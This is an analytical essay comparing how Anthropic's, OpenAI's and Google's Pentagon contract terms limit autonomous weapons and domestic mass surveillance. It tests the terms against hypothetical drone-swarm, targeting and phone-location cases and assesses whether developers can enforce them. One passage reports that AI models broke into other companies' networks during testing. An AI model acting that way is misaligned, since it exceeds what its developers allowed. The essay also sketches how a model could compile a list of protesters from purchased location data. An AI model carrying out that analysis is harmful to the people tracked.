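Even a ban leaves some cases unclear. A laser that shoots down unmanned drones kills nobody, so it might not count as "lethal" warfare, but it could still be a fully autonomous weapon in Amodei's sense. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had raised a similar case with Anthropic, in which hundreds of drones attack a base at night, too many for people to fight off, and an AI-controlled laser destroys them. According to Michael, Anthropic agreed to an exception. He said its suggestion to phone for exceptions came up over a second case, hypersonic missiles that leave 90 seconds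 to respond. Anthropic has called this account "patently false".

OpenAI's February clause applies only if some other rule requires human control. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) explains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches differ in who interprets the limit. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI tied its limits to laws and policies, which in practice the Pentagon interprets when it acts.

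OpenAI's public red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." A spokesperson repeated it to Biddle in September and said that the signed agreement reflects it. But the published clause is less strict than the red line because it includes a condition.

The word "direct" is also open to interpretation. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military policies. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she expects that OpenAI would accept the use of its models in an autonomous weapon and look for a permitted role for them.

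The July principles confirm much of her reading. They state that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". People must instead make informed decisions about the conditions of deployment, including the type of target and how long and where the system may operate. This requirement is close to the Pentagon's standard.

Google's clause is broad but has the weakest verb. A wire report carried by CGTN (2026) quotes the full sentence, which covers autonomous weapons "(including target selection)". OpenAI's July principles also name the selection of targets, but its February clause does not. Google's clause calls for "appropriate" human "control" as well as oversight, which sounds stricter than judgment. But the parties agreed only that the system "should not" be used in these ways, and the reported contract gives Google no veto over lawful operations.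 The word "appropriate" also leaves the Pentagon room to decide how much control is enough.

### Why a limit tied to Pentagon policy forbids little

OpenAI's February clause bans autonomous direction of weapons only where policy requires human control. Critics point out that the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate levels of human judgment but does not require a human decision on each attack. The clause therefore does not cover most of the weapons that people have in mind when they hear "no autonomous weapons".

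A government lawyer could go further and argue that the clause forbids nothing, because the directive requires judgment, not control, and so the condition is never met. OpenAI could fairly reply that courts try not to read a contract term as meaningless. The clause probably does cover a weapon that an officer must control under a specific rule or order, but that is still much less than the slogan implies.

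Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post whose anonymous writers consulted an expert in national security law, adds that the department that wants to use the weapon also decides what is "appropriate". Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI concluded that the contract's only real restriction beyond obeying the law is that the Pentagon must follow its own policy, which it can change whenever it wants.

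OpenAI answered that the contract locks in the rules as they stood at signing. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" in that sense.

Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that OpenAI's published text does not fix the applicable law at the date of signing. Their most relevant precedent is the Supreme Court's 1996 decision in *United States v. Winstar*. Savings banks had agreed with regulators to comply with "all applicable statutes", and the court read this to include future laws. To fix the law, lawyers can write a freezing clause, which states that later changes will not affect the agreement. Such clauses occur mainly in international investment contracts, and OpenAI's published text does not contain one.

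Some of their other precedents support the argument less well. In a 1911 case, the court held that a railway could not honour a couple's free lifetime passes after Congress banned free travel. That decision shows that a new prohibition overrides an old promise, whereas the worry about OpenAI's contract is that the Pentagon will relax its policy. The railway case would not stop the Pentagon from promising a supplier to keep to a stricter standard than its policy requires.

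The contract's text gives OpenAI's answer only weak support. The contract's one dated reference to the directive is in its sentence about testing. Howard and Versweyveld read even that as a description of the directive rather than a promise by the Pentagon, though a court might see it as an obligation.

The larger problem is that the 2023 directive already lets the military develop and field fully autonomous weapons if they pass testing and senior review. If OpenAI is right about the date, its clause protects against a looser future policy, but freezing the present policy would still allow the weapons that the company's slogan rules out.

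A limit that follows the law could also become stricter. If Congress required a human decision on each attack, the February clause would forbid more, as long as it refers to the law at the time of use. Under OpenAI's reading, the clause would not change, but the new law would still bind the Pentagon.

OpenAI has two other answers that do not depend on this wording. It says that it deploys only through the cloud and that it controls its own safeguards. Whether these measures could stop a forbidden use is a technical question, and they do not change what the Pentagon has promised.

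### Anthropic's argument from reliability

Anthropic's ban has the firmest wording, but the reason for it is partly temporary. In a 26 February statement signed by Amodei, the company says today's frontier systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and promises not to "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". It also argues that, without proper oversight, such weapons cannot be trusted to show the judgment of professional troops.

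These objections all concern present conditions, so if the models became reliable and someone built the missing guardrails, Anthropic's stated reasons for refusing would no longer apply.

Anthropic has not said what would count as reliable enough. The statement gives no error rate and names no test or outside body to decide. Shoker objects that the commitment could therefore change on grounds outsiders cannot check. She also reads Amodei as open to weapons under looser conditions than current US policy allows, but his text does not go that far. He asked for proper oversight and guardrails, and Pentagon policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons either.

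The reliability argument looks sincere, because Anthropic offered to help make the weapons more reliable, which a company that wanted to prevent them would be unlikely to do. But the argument supports the limit only while the weapons are unreliable. If the Pentagon produced good test results for a swarm next year, Anthropic would have to find fault with the tests, relax the limit or give a new reason for it.

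A reliable weapon must hit the right target, stay within its area, stop when its time runs out and obey an order to break off. AI models can become more capable without improving as much on the last three. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, pointed out to Biddle that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed cases in which their models broke into other companies' networks during testing. Those models were skilled enough to break in, but they went where their developers did not want them to go, which would be a serious failure in a weapon even if its aim were perfect.

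Other arguments against these weapons depend less on reliability, or not at all. The *All Lawful Use* post argues that soldiers are a check on the abuse of power because they can refuse an illegal order to fire on protesters or join a coup. A robotic force that always obeyed would remove that check, and a more reliable one would remove it more completely. Human Rights Watch objects that it would be hard to hold an operator or developer responsible for the decisions of an opaque system. A company that based its ban on either argument would have less reason to lift it when the technology improved. Anthropic's remark about the judgment of professional troops resembles the argument about soldiers, but its statement does not mention illegal orders.

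### One drone swarm under four texts

Suppose a commander tells a group of drones, "For the next two hours, find and strike armoured vehicles between the river and the road." An AI model turns the order into a plan, and the drones search the area. The model selects which vehicles to attack, and nobody approves the individual strikes.

Under the Pentagon's directive, this would be an autonomous weapon because the commander has chosen a type of target rather than a particular group of vehicles. The military could still use the weapon if it had passed the required tests and senior review.

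Anthropic's ban applies if the commander cannot watch the swarm or call it off, because the human is then out of the loop. If the commander can see what the drones are doing and stop them, Amodei's word "entirely" suggests that the ban does not apply, even though the model picks the targets. The older phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" might cover both cases, since the strikes are lethal and the swarm chooses them.

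**OpenAI's February clause** probably allows the swarm. The model is directing autonomous weapons, but no general law or Pentagon policy requires a human to control each strike. OpenAI could object if the Pentagon had skipped the testing mentioned in the contract.

**OpenAI's July principles.** The commander's order specifies a type of target, a time limit and an area, which is almost everything the principles call for. OpenAI would still subject the project to "heightened scrutiny" because the swarm carries out a critical part of targeting. OpenAI could reject the project if the commander did not understand how the swarm would behave, or if the order had no time limit.

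**Google's clause** explicitly mentions target selection, which the swarm does, so the question is whether there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The Pentagon would point to the commander's order and the limits in it. Google could reply that nobody controls which vehicle the swarm selects. But the contract only says that the system "should not" be used this way, and Google cannot veto a lawful operation.

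Changing one fact can matter more than changing the supplier. If the enemy jams the radio link after 20 minutes, the commander has still set the type of target, the area and the time, so OpenAI's two texts apply much as before. But Anthropic's ban now clearly covers the remaining 100 minutes, because no human can intervene. Google's objection becomes stronger, though Google still has no veto.

### Google leaves the drone-swarm contest

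The developers faced a real version of this case in January 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, announced a contest worth up to $100 million for software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a fleet of unmanned vehicles. A senior official said the software would "directly impact the lethality" of these systems (DIU, 2026). The general leading the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group said that the human, as "the ethical decision maker", must always understand what the system is doing and why.

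Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) gives examples of orders the software must interpret. One tells the vehicles to hold position and wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software must also work when communications come and go, and may eventually have to run without a cloud connection. The competition guidance calls for realistic displays of what the machines are doing on their own, so that operators don't wrongly believe they are in control.

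The drone swarm contest was planned in five phases, starting with software and moving on to real vehicles. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, a Bloomberg story, later phases would cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A company could therefore enter to translate voice commands and later find that the project had moved on to attacks.

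Google withdrew on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). The withdrawal followed the internal ethics review, although Google officially blamed a lack of resources. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* repeats a Google spokesperson's second explanation, that the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective".

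The review's reasoning is not public, so it is unclear which feature of the contest troubled the reviewers. No published rule forced Google to leave, because it had deleted its pledge on weapons a year earlier. The decision is good evidence that Google's internal review can stop a weapons project, but it covered only one contest and does not bind the company in future.

Anthropic, which had the strictest wording, also entered the contest. It proposed using Claude to translate a commander's intent into digital instructions and to coordinate the drones, but not to choose targets or make weapons decisions. According to a person familiar with the bid, Anthropic did not think this crossed its red line, because a human could monitor the system and stop it. It also proposed a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The organisers did not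 choose Anthropic's proposal, and Bloomberg could not find out why.

Anthropic's reasoning works for a supervised swarm in which other software picks the targets. It would be harder to defend in the later phases, or once the drones lost contact with their operator. Anthropic would then have had to withdraw or claim that coordinating the drones was separate from the attack.

Two of the winning bids, including one led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition, named OpenAI as a partner. OpenAI, which was to help translate spoken commands, said that any support would stay within its usage policies. Shoker doubts that this assurance tells the public much. Its meaning depends on whether a tool that passes on orders to attack counts as helping to build a weapon, or whether the model can be judged apart from the system around it. She considers the trigger the part of an autonomous weapon least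 related to AI.

She is right that the translation step matters. "Strike the vehicles near the bridge" is ambiguous, and software that interprets "near" as 500 metres instead of 100 helps determine what the drones will attack. A system that repeats the exact area back to the commander and waits for confirmation leaves much more of that decision to a person. The companies described their roles too briefly to show which kind of system they had in mind.

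### A model that ranks targets

All four texts allow more when a person approves each strike. For example, a model might analyze drone footage and intercepted messages, then give an officer a ranked list of targets. The officer then decides which to attack. People in the field call this decision support, and under the Pentagon's directive the weapon that carries out the strike is usually semi-autonomous.

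The US military apparently already uses Claude to help find targets. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the war with Iran through Maven Smart System, a military platform from the software company Palantir. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US command in the region used Claude for "target identification". Neither use would break Anthropic's red line if a person made the final choice.

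Anthropic's earlier terms may have been stricter. Michael told Pirate Wires he had inherited 25 pages of restrictions on Claude, including a ban on planning kinetic strikes (attacks using physical force, such as bombings). The two limits Anthropic kept in 2026 do not include that ban.

OpenAI's February clause also allows the ranking, because the model does not "independently direct" a weapon. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it for help prioritising drone strikes, a request the Pentagon's contract does not rule out.

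Google's clause might apply, since ranking is part of target selection. But the Pentagon could easily answer that an officer who reviews the list provides human oversight.

Human approval can become a formality. An officer who must review 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has an average of 96 seconds for each, if they take no breaks. The officer may see only the model's summary, and may come to trust it after a few days without an obvious mistake. The model is then in practice choosing most of the targets, although the weapon is still classified as semi-autonomous.

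Only OpenAI's July principles address this problem directly. They require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warn that reviewers may defer to a system or lack the time to assess its output. When OpenAI reviews a targeting tool, it should consider how close the tool is to the use of force and whether people can manage it effectively. Here the July principles are stricter than Anthropic's red line, which depends on whether a human is in the loop and sets no standard for what that human must do. But the Pentagon has not agreed to the July principles, which set no maximum number of targets per officer or minimum review time.

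### A model that writes guidance software

In the last case, the model is used only during development. An engineer at a defence company asks it to write code that keeps a missile on course towards a vehicle that a gunner has already selected. None of the Pentagon texts forbids this, because the finished weapon is semi-autonomous.

The engineer then asks for a module that recognises armoured vehicles and picks one to attack if the gunner has not chosen a target. Much of the steering code stays the same, but the missile can now select its own targets. In his statement, Amodei refuses to let AI systems "power" such a weapon. "Power" clearly covers Claude running inside the missile, but it may not cover ordinary code that Claude wrote months earlier. His promise not to knowingly supply a dangerous product is broader, but the product Anthropic supplied was a coding assistant.

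OpenAI's February clause has a similar gap. A model that writes a missile's software is not directing a weapon, and the missile would run without any connection to OpenAI. The sentence about testing might still apply if a court treated the model's code as a "use of AI" in the missile.

The July principles fit this case better because they cover OpenAI's support for systems that limit human judgment, whoever or whatever runs them. If the gunner had to set an area and a time limit before the missile could choose a target, OpenAI might approve the work after close review. Google's phrase "used for" could also cover writing the code, but again the contract gives the company little power to object.

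The 2025 contracts with all four developers named "autonomous systems" as one area in which the companies would refine their models. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told Biddle that this casts doubt on the limits the companies later announced. The phrase could refer to an unarmed supply truck or a surveillance drone, so it doesn't prove that any of them agreed to build autonomous weapons. But it does mean that from the start the arrangement included work on machines that can later carry weapons.

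A weapon can choose its own targets without a large language model on board. Biddle cites a New York Times report from August about fully autonomous drones that run machine-learning software on Nvidia chips. A limit on where a large model may run would not affect these drones, even if a large model had written their software.

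## What do the limits on domestic surveillance forbid, and what do they allow?

The dispute over domestic surveillance starts with what counts as surveillance. The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that Anthropic's limit was unnecessary because the law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026) objects that the government's definition leaves out two large activities, buying Americans' data from brokers and collecting their messages while spying on foreigners.

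### Why surveillance can be lawful and still cover everyone

In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's past locations. In June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the court extended this reasoning to shorter periods, because even a brief record can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. In both cases the government had demanded the records, but agencies maintain that they don't need a warrant to buy such records.

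Many companies collect people's locations through phone apps, and brokers buy and resell the data. The ACLU and CDT, two civil liberties groups, list some of the Pentagon's purchases in their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in court to support Anthropic. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its analysts needed only internal approval to search the data. US Special Operations Command bought a tool called Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the phones inside it and follow any one of them elsewhere. Another broker sold data from a weather app and a popular Muslim prayer app to the military.

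The Pentagon's own rules do little to stop it from buying data about US persons. A 2016 manual lets staff deliberately collect "publicly available" information about US persons if they reasonably believe that the department needs it for one of its functions. The manual counts information for sale to the public as publicly available. A 2024 framework for the intelligence agencies calls for extra protection of sensitive commercial data, but each agency decides which data are sensitive.

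Until recently, the labour that surveillance required protected people more than these rules did. During the Vietnam War, the Army had about 1,500 agents watching civil rights groups, anti-war demonstrators and others, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about 67 per agent. Astral Codex Ten's guest writers point out that no agency could read every text message sent in a month to find those about a particular dissident. It could search for the dissident's name, but the dissident could avoid using it. A language model can read all the messages and work out whom they concern. The writers warn that a government could use such a model to give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score, and they believe current law allows this with purchased data.

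Language models also make it easier to join datasets. Older tools usually needed a shared identifier, such as a phone number. Just Security cites recent studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details. Models can also infer people's politics from text that never mentions politics, so an analyst can start with an opinion and search for people who seem to hold it.

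Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wants to conduct domestic mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. But *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, from the privacy group EPIC, cites a New York Times report that the government had wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. Both accounts could be right, because officials who don't regard the analysis of purchased data as surveillance can sincerely deny any plan for mass surveillance and still want to do that analysis.

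### The words in each text

xAI has published no surveillance clause for its Pentagon work. The other three companies' limits are in five texts.

| Text | Operative words | Who is protected | What the wording may let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms for Pentagon users, before the 2026 dispute | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | "Americans", with no public definition | Surveillance of small groups; foreign intelligence |
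| OpenAI's contract, February 2026 | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | US persons | Monitoring under some constraint; data that anyone can buy |
| OpenAI's contract, March addition | Not "intentionally used for domestic surveillance"; no "deliberate tracking", including with purchased data | US persons and nationals | Americans' data gathered in pursuit of someone else; most foreigners living in the country |
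| OpenAI's principles, July 2026 | No domestic "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" | Everyone within a government's jurisdiction | Programmes that officials have authorised and partly constrained |
| Google's contract, April 2026, as reported | "Should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance "without appropriate human oversight and control" | Not stated | Surveillance that people supervise |

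Anthropic's ban covers only "mass" surveillance. Tracking every phone in a city would surely count, but tracking the 300 phones at one union meeting might not. OpenAI's March addition omits "mass", so on its face it protects even a single American. In that respect it is stricter than Anthropic's ban, which the Pentagon refused to accept.

OpenAI's February wording is much weaker, because a programme that requires a supervisor's approval or sets a date for deleting the data is arguably not "unconstrained".

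Critics worry about the word "intentionally" in the March addition. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the caveat about intent was "the get out of jail free card". The worry comes from how officials have used similar words. In 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA was routinely collecting such data. Intelligence agencies also call Americans' data "incidental" even when they know in advance that surveillance of foreigners will collect it.

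That criticism is strongest when applied to collection. An agency can buy a worldwide dataset, say that it is looking for foreigners, and keep the Americans' records. But it would have a much harder time claiming that it asked a question about those Americans unintentionally.

None of the published contract text defines "surveillance". Brad Carson, the former Army general counsel, doubted that the Pentagon would call it surveillance if a model compiled dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases. OpenAI's March addition partly addresses this concern by prohibiting "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with purchased data, but a government lawyer could argue that a one-time analysis of old records is none of these. OpenAI's July principles close this gap by including "analysis".

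Google's clause, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, seems to require human oversight for surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the Pentagon could meet the condition by having analysts supervise the monitoring of a whole city. Human oversight is a sensible condition for weapons, because the danger is that a machine will kill someone without a person's decision, but mass surveillance is dangerous even when people fully control it.

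If it holds, the exclusion of intelligence agencies that OpenAI announced in March keeps its models away from some of the best-known buyers of Americans' data, including the DIA and the NSA, which has bought records that can reveal web browsing. But it doesn't obviously cover the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which bought similar records, or Special Operations Command, which is a fighting force. An intelligence agency might also pass its data to a military office that has access to the models.

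### A year of phone records from one city

Suppose a Pentagon office that is not an intelligence agency buys a year of phone-location records for an American city and asks a model to list the people who regularly attend protests. If the data gave the position of 200,000 phones every 15 minutes, it would contain about 7 billion records.

The model finds the times and places of the year's protests in news reports. It picks out the phones that were near each protest, drops those there every day, which probably belong to residents and shop workers, and keeps any phone that was at five protests or more. Then it checks where each remaining phone spends the night and looks for a name at that address in another commercial database. The final list will also include reporters, street vendors and police officers.

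Conventional software could do much of this. The model mainly helps by letting one analyst do it with requests in plain English and by finding names in messy sources such as social media posts. A developer's refusal would therefore make the list slower and more expensive to produce, but not impossible.

The government reads the law as requiring no warrant for the purchase. A court might still object if an agency singled out protesters. But the ACLU and CDT explain that the government often doesn't tell people it has watched them, and when they sue, it argues that they can't show it did.

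Anthropic's ban would cover the request on any ordinary reading, because the agency is examining a whole city's movements to find people by their politics. The legality of the purchase doesn't change that. The Pentagon could argue that analysing purchased data isn't surveillance, but the talks reportedly broke down over commercial data, which suggests that both sides expected the ban to apply to it.

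OpenAI's February text alone would probably allow the list, because records that anyone can buy are not clearly "private information" and the office could cite its internal approval as a constraint.

The March addition should forbid the list, because the office is deliberately using purchased data to track Americans. The office might claim that it only wants to protect a nearby base from unrest, or rely on the addition's opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws". Neither argument is strong when the office has asked for a list of protesters. The addition would not protect a foreign student on the list, but location records don't show citizenship, so the office couldn't leave out the Americans without first identifying everyone.

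OpenAI's July principles also protect the student, but whether they forbid making the list depends on whether the analysis is "unauthorized or unconstrained", and a commander may have authorised it for a limited purpose. They more clearly forbid the office from using the list to deny people jobs. That would break OpenAI's rule against retaliating for the lawful exercise of rights, and probably its rule against inferring sensitive traits and using them to put people at a disadvantage.

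Under Google's clause, the office could say that an analyst reviews the names and that this is appropriate oversight. Google could object but not veto the work.

### When the target is a foreigner

The limits give much less protection if the agency starts with someone abroad. Suppose the target belongs to a European group that the United States has designated a terrorist organisation, and he exchanges messages with ten people in the same American city. The agency collects his messages under Section 702, the 2008 amendment on targeting foreigners, and asks the model what the ten Americans have written about protests.

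ACLU and CDT report that the government uses Section 702 against nearly 300,000 foreign targets and collects hundreds of millions of communications a year. The law treats the Americans' messages among them as incidental. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the rules, an agency may not set out to collect Americans' data in bulk, but it may keep data it obtains incidentally and search it for particular people.

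Anthropic would probably not object to a search of one foreigner's messages. Amodei wrote that it supports AI for "lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions", and the two civil liberties groups cite a press report that it did not object to the use of its tools on information collected under the foreign surveillance law. The groups support Anthropic, but say that this raises important questions about where it has drawn its line. OpenAI's contract requires a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", which the agency has. The July principles allow intelligence work that is authorised and limited. Google's clause concerns domestic mass surveillance, and such a search hardly qualifies.

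OpenAI's March addition may apply if the analyst next asks for a full profile of one of the ten Americans, because that person becomes the subject and the profile is deliberate. An agency could still argue that it is investigating the European group. Anthropic's ban would not cover a single profile, because it isn't "mass" surveillance.

The limits are harder to apply at scale. If each of the 300,000 targets had ten American contacts and none overlapped, the same request would reach 3 million Americans. Each search might look narrow, but most people would call all of them together mass surveillance. None of the published clauses specifies whether to judge requests one at a time or together.

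A foreign connection may not be hard to find. According to Just Security, the Trump administration has designated alleged affiliates of the antifa movement in Europe, and a 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism calls for investigations of American organisations and their funders under a law on foreign agents. An agency interested in the protesters might therefore collect information on some of them by surveilling a foreign target, under rules that all three companies accept in principle.

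### Police and immigration agencies

The Pentagon contracts don't govern what a police department or Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) does with a model. Those agencies' use falls under the developers' public policies or the agencies' own contracts.

Several rules in Anthropic's public policy would forbid fulfilling a police request for a list of protesters. The policy bans non-consensual tracking, predictive policing, "monitoring in law enforcement investigations" and unmasking anonymous people in order to surveil them. These rules protect everyone, whatever their nationality. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the new version drew on misuse the company had seen over the previous year, including in surveillance.

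Some evidence suggests that Anthropic applies these rules to federal agencies. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, September 2025) cites two senior officials who said the company had recently refused to let contractors working with federal law enforcement use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic's policy also limited what the FBI, the Secret Service and ICE could do with its models.

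The refusals caused practical trouble because in some cases Claude was the only leading model cleared for top secret work. The officials complained that Anthropic's terms were vague and suspected that it enforced them according to its politics. Albergotti noted that the policy did not define domestic surveillance in police work, which supports the complaint about vagueness. There is little evidence of politically motivated enforcement. Anthropic declined to comment and the public has not seen the requests, so the public cannot check whether the company treated similar customers differently.

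OpenAI's policy at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that legally authorised monitoring was acceptable. Its July principles apply to police as well as soldiers, and they don't rule out investigations. A detective could probably get approval to use a model on one suspect's phone records, obtained with a warrant. Mass surveillance of a city's residents would be off limits, but the words "unauthorized or unconstrained" leave police with the same doubt as military commanders about what is forbidden.

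Google's surveillance clause is in its Pentagon contract, so it doesn't protect against surveillance by civilian agencies. Alex Turner criticised that contract while he worked at Google DeepMind and has since resigned. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he charges that the company "supports the immigration enforcement supply chain".

The Pentagon could also produce a list for civilian agencies. OpenAI's February text bars domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law", and federal law lets the military share some information with civilian agencies. The March addition would prevent the Pentagon from deliberately using OpenAI's models to track American citizens and permanent residents for ICE. It would not protect people on temporary visas or without legal status, whom ICE is most likely to be looking for. OpenAI's July principles would protect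 them, but the Pentagon has not agreed to those principles.

Immigration agencies already have other tools. The ACLU and CDT describe a Customs and Border Protection programme that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop. Just Security describes a Palantir tool that ICE has used to link government and commercial records. Neither source says that these systems run on a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

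### Should the limits protect only a country's own people?

The limits in the contracts protect an American in Chicago but not a Kenyan in Nairobi, though mass surveillance invades the privacy of both equally. Critics see this as arbitrary. Foreigners may have more to fear from surveillance. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, once said that "we kill people based on metadata", apparently referring to drone strikes abroad. Foreigners also cannot vote out the officials who approve surveillance programmes.

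Supporters of the limits reply that domestic surveillance can threaten democracy. A government can arrest, tax and prosecute the people it rules, and they are supposed to control it through elections, the press and protest. If officials can list everyone who opposes them, they can use those powers to stay in office. Spying on people in another country doesn't help officials escape their own voters in the same way. OpenAI similarly warns that mass domestic surveillance can undermine the relationship between a government and the people under its jurisdiction. It adds that states generally recognise a need for foreign intelligence, under appropriate limits.

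The argument gives a good reason for a stricter rule at home, but it doesn't show that surveillance abroad needs no limit, and it doesn't justify drawing the line at citizenship. A foreign student in Chicago cannot vote, but the government can detain and deport her for what she says at a protest, and others may keep quiet after seeing it happen. OpenAI's July definition fits the democratic argument better than Anthropic's "Americans" or the "U.S. persons" in OpenAI's contract, because it covers everyone within a government's jurisdiction. It also applies to every government that uses OpenAI's tools, so Britain could not use them for mass surveillance of people in Britain, though the United States still could.

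A developer could limit surveillance without regard to nationality. Microsoft's president stated such a limit when the company cut off services to an Israeli military unit. But a developer that adopted one would have to turn down some foreign intelligence work. For example, press reports based on Snowden's documents revealed that the NSA had recorded every mobile phone call in the Bahamas. The bans on domestic surveillance would not stop an agency from using a model to search those recordings today, except where an American was the subject.

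## Can a developer detect and stop a forbidden use?

To enforce a limit, a developer has to know that a customer has broken it, and on a public service it can often find out. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (Hussain, 2026) cites the case as confirmation that the risk is practical. OpenAI could act because the requests arrived on its own systems, where it could trace them and close the accounts.

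On a classified network, the Pentagon decides which software runs, who may read the records and what information may leave. What a developer can still see or stop there depends on its contract and on who operates the model.

### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". But the published excerpts contain no termination clause, and government contracts differ from most others because the standard purchasing rules can require a supplier to keep working during a dispute. OpenAI's agreement grew out of a prototype deal, so different rules may apply.

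Even a developer with a clear right to end its contract might not be able to stop a forbidden use quickly. The White House memorandum of June 2026 bars suppliers from disabling, without the government's approval, a model that the military depends on. When the Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude, it needed until September to move about 90% of its classified work elsewhere. A developer also has to learn of a breach in some other way before it can respond by ending the contract.

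### Filters, classifiers and logs

A developer's safety system usually includes classifiers, models that read requests and answers and estimate how likely they are to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimated likelihood is high enough, the system blocks the exchange or flags it for a person to review. Logs let reviewers look for patterns across many past requests, and they matter most for surveillance, where each search can look harmless by itself.

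The volume of requests makes a forbidden use hard to detect and stop. Suppose military staff send a model a million requests a day, and 100 of them serve a forbidden purpose. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag about 1,090 requests, of which 90 would be real breaches. Reviewers with security clearances would have to pick out those 90 every day.

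A developer might also lack the facts it needs to detect a forbidden use. Whether a strike crosses the line on autonomous weapons depends on whether an officer approves it, which may happen in another system after the model has answered. Legal terms can also be hard to interpret. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* quotes Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University as saying that "whole armies of lawyers" were trying to interpret the phrase "illegal surveillance of Americans". A classifier can't apply a phrase more reliably than the people who label its training examples.

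OpenAI has the strongest position on paper. It keeps full discretion over its safety stack, and wrote in February that its set-up "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", including by running and updating classifiers. When OpenAI made that prediction, Claude was still the only model deployed on classified networks and OpenAI's was not ready, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi's commentary on the dispute.

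OpenAI's discretion may also conflict with the June memorandum, which covers degrading or modifying a model as well as disabling it. If an updated OpenAI classifier began to block a task that officers had been doing for months, the Pentagon could call that a degradation. Neither side has publicly explained which rule would prevail.

Google must help adjust its filters when the government asks, according to press reports of its contract. The Pentagon could therefore ask Google to loosen a filter that blocked a lawful use Google disliked. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* (2026) reports that employees who opposed the deal feared Google would lose the ability to monitor its AI once it entered a classified environment, and so would not learn of such uses.

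### Hosting in the cloud

SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's agreement allows its models only in "cloud networks". A model in the cloud runs in a data centre, and users send requests to it over a network. The service's operator can in principle record every request and cut off a user.

However, the operator may not be the developer. In late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a Palantir platform approved for data up to "secret", so Claude also ran in a cloud. But Anthropic could not see what military users asked or switch the model off, as it later told the court in California.

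According to TechRadar, several OpenAI employees revealed that the Pentagon had used the company's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud while OpenAI's rules forbade military use. Microsoft had a licence to the technology, and the Azure version was not subject to the same policies. Cloud hosting therefore helps a developer enforce its rules only if the developer runs the service itself or the host agrees to enforce them.

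### Does the cloud rule out autonomous weapons?

OpenAI argues that a model supplied under a cloud-only contract cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on the device itself, known as edge deployment.

The argument holds for weapons that must act without a connection, because a drone cannot use a remote model if the enemy jams its radio link. It also holds for weapons that must act within seconds. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves nearly 140 metres in ten seconds, so a drone that waited that long for a remote answer would need its own software to track the vehicle. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has even less time.

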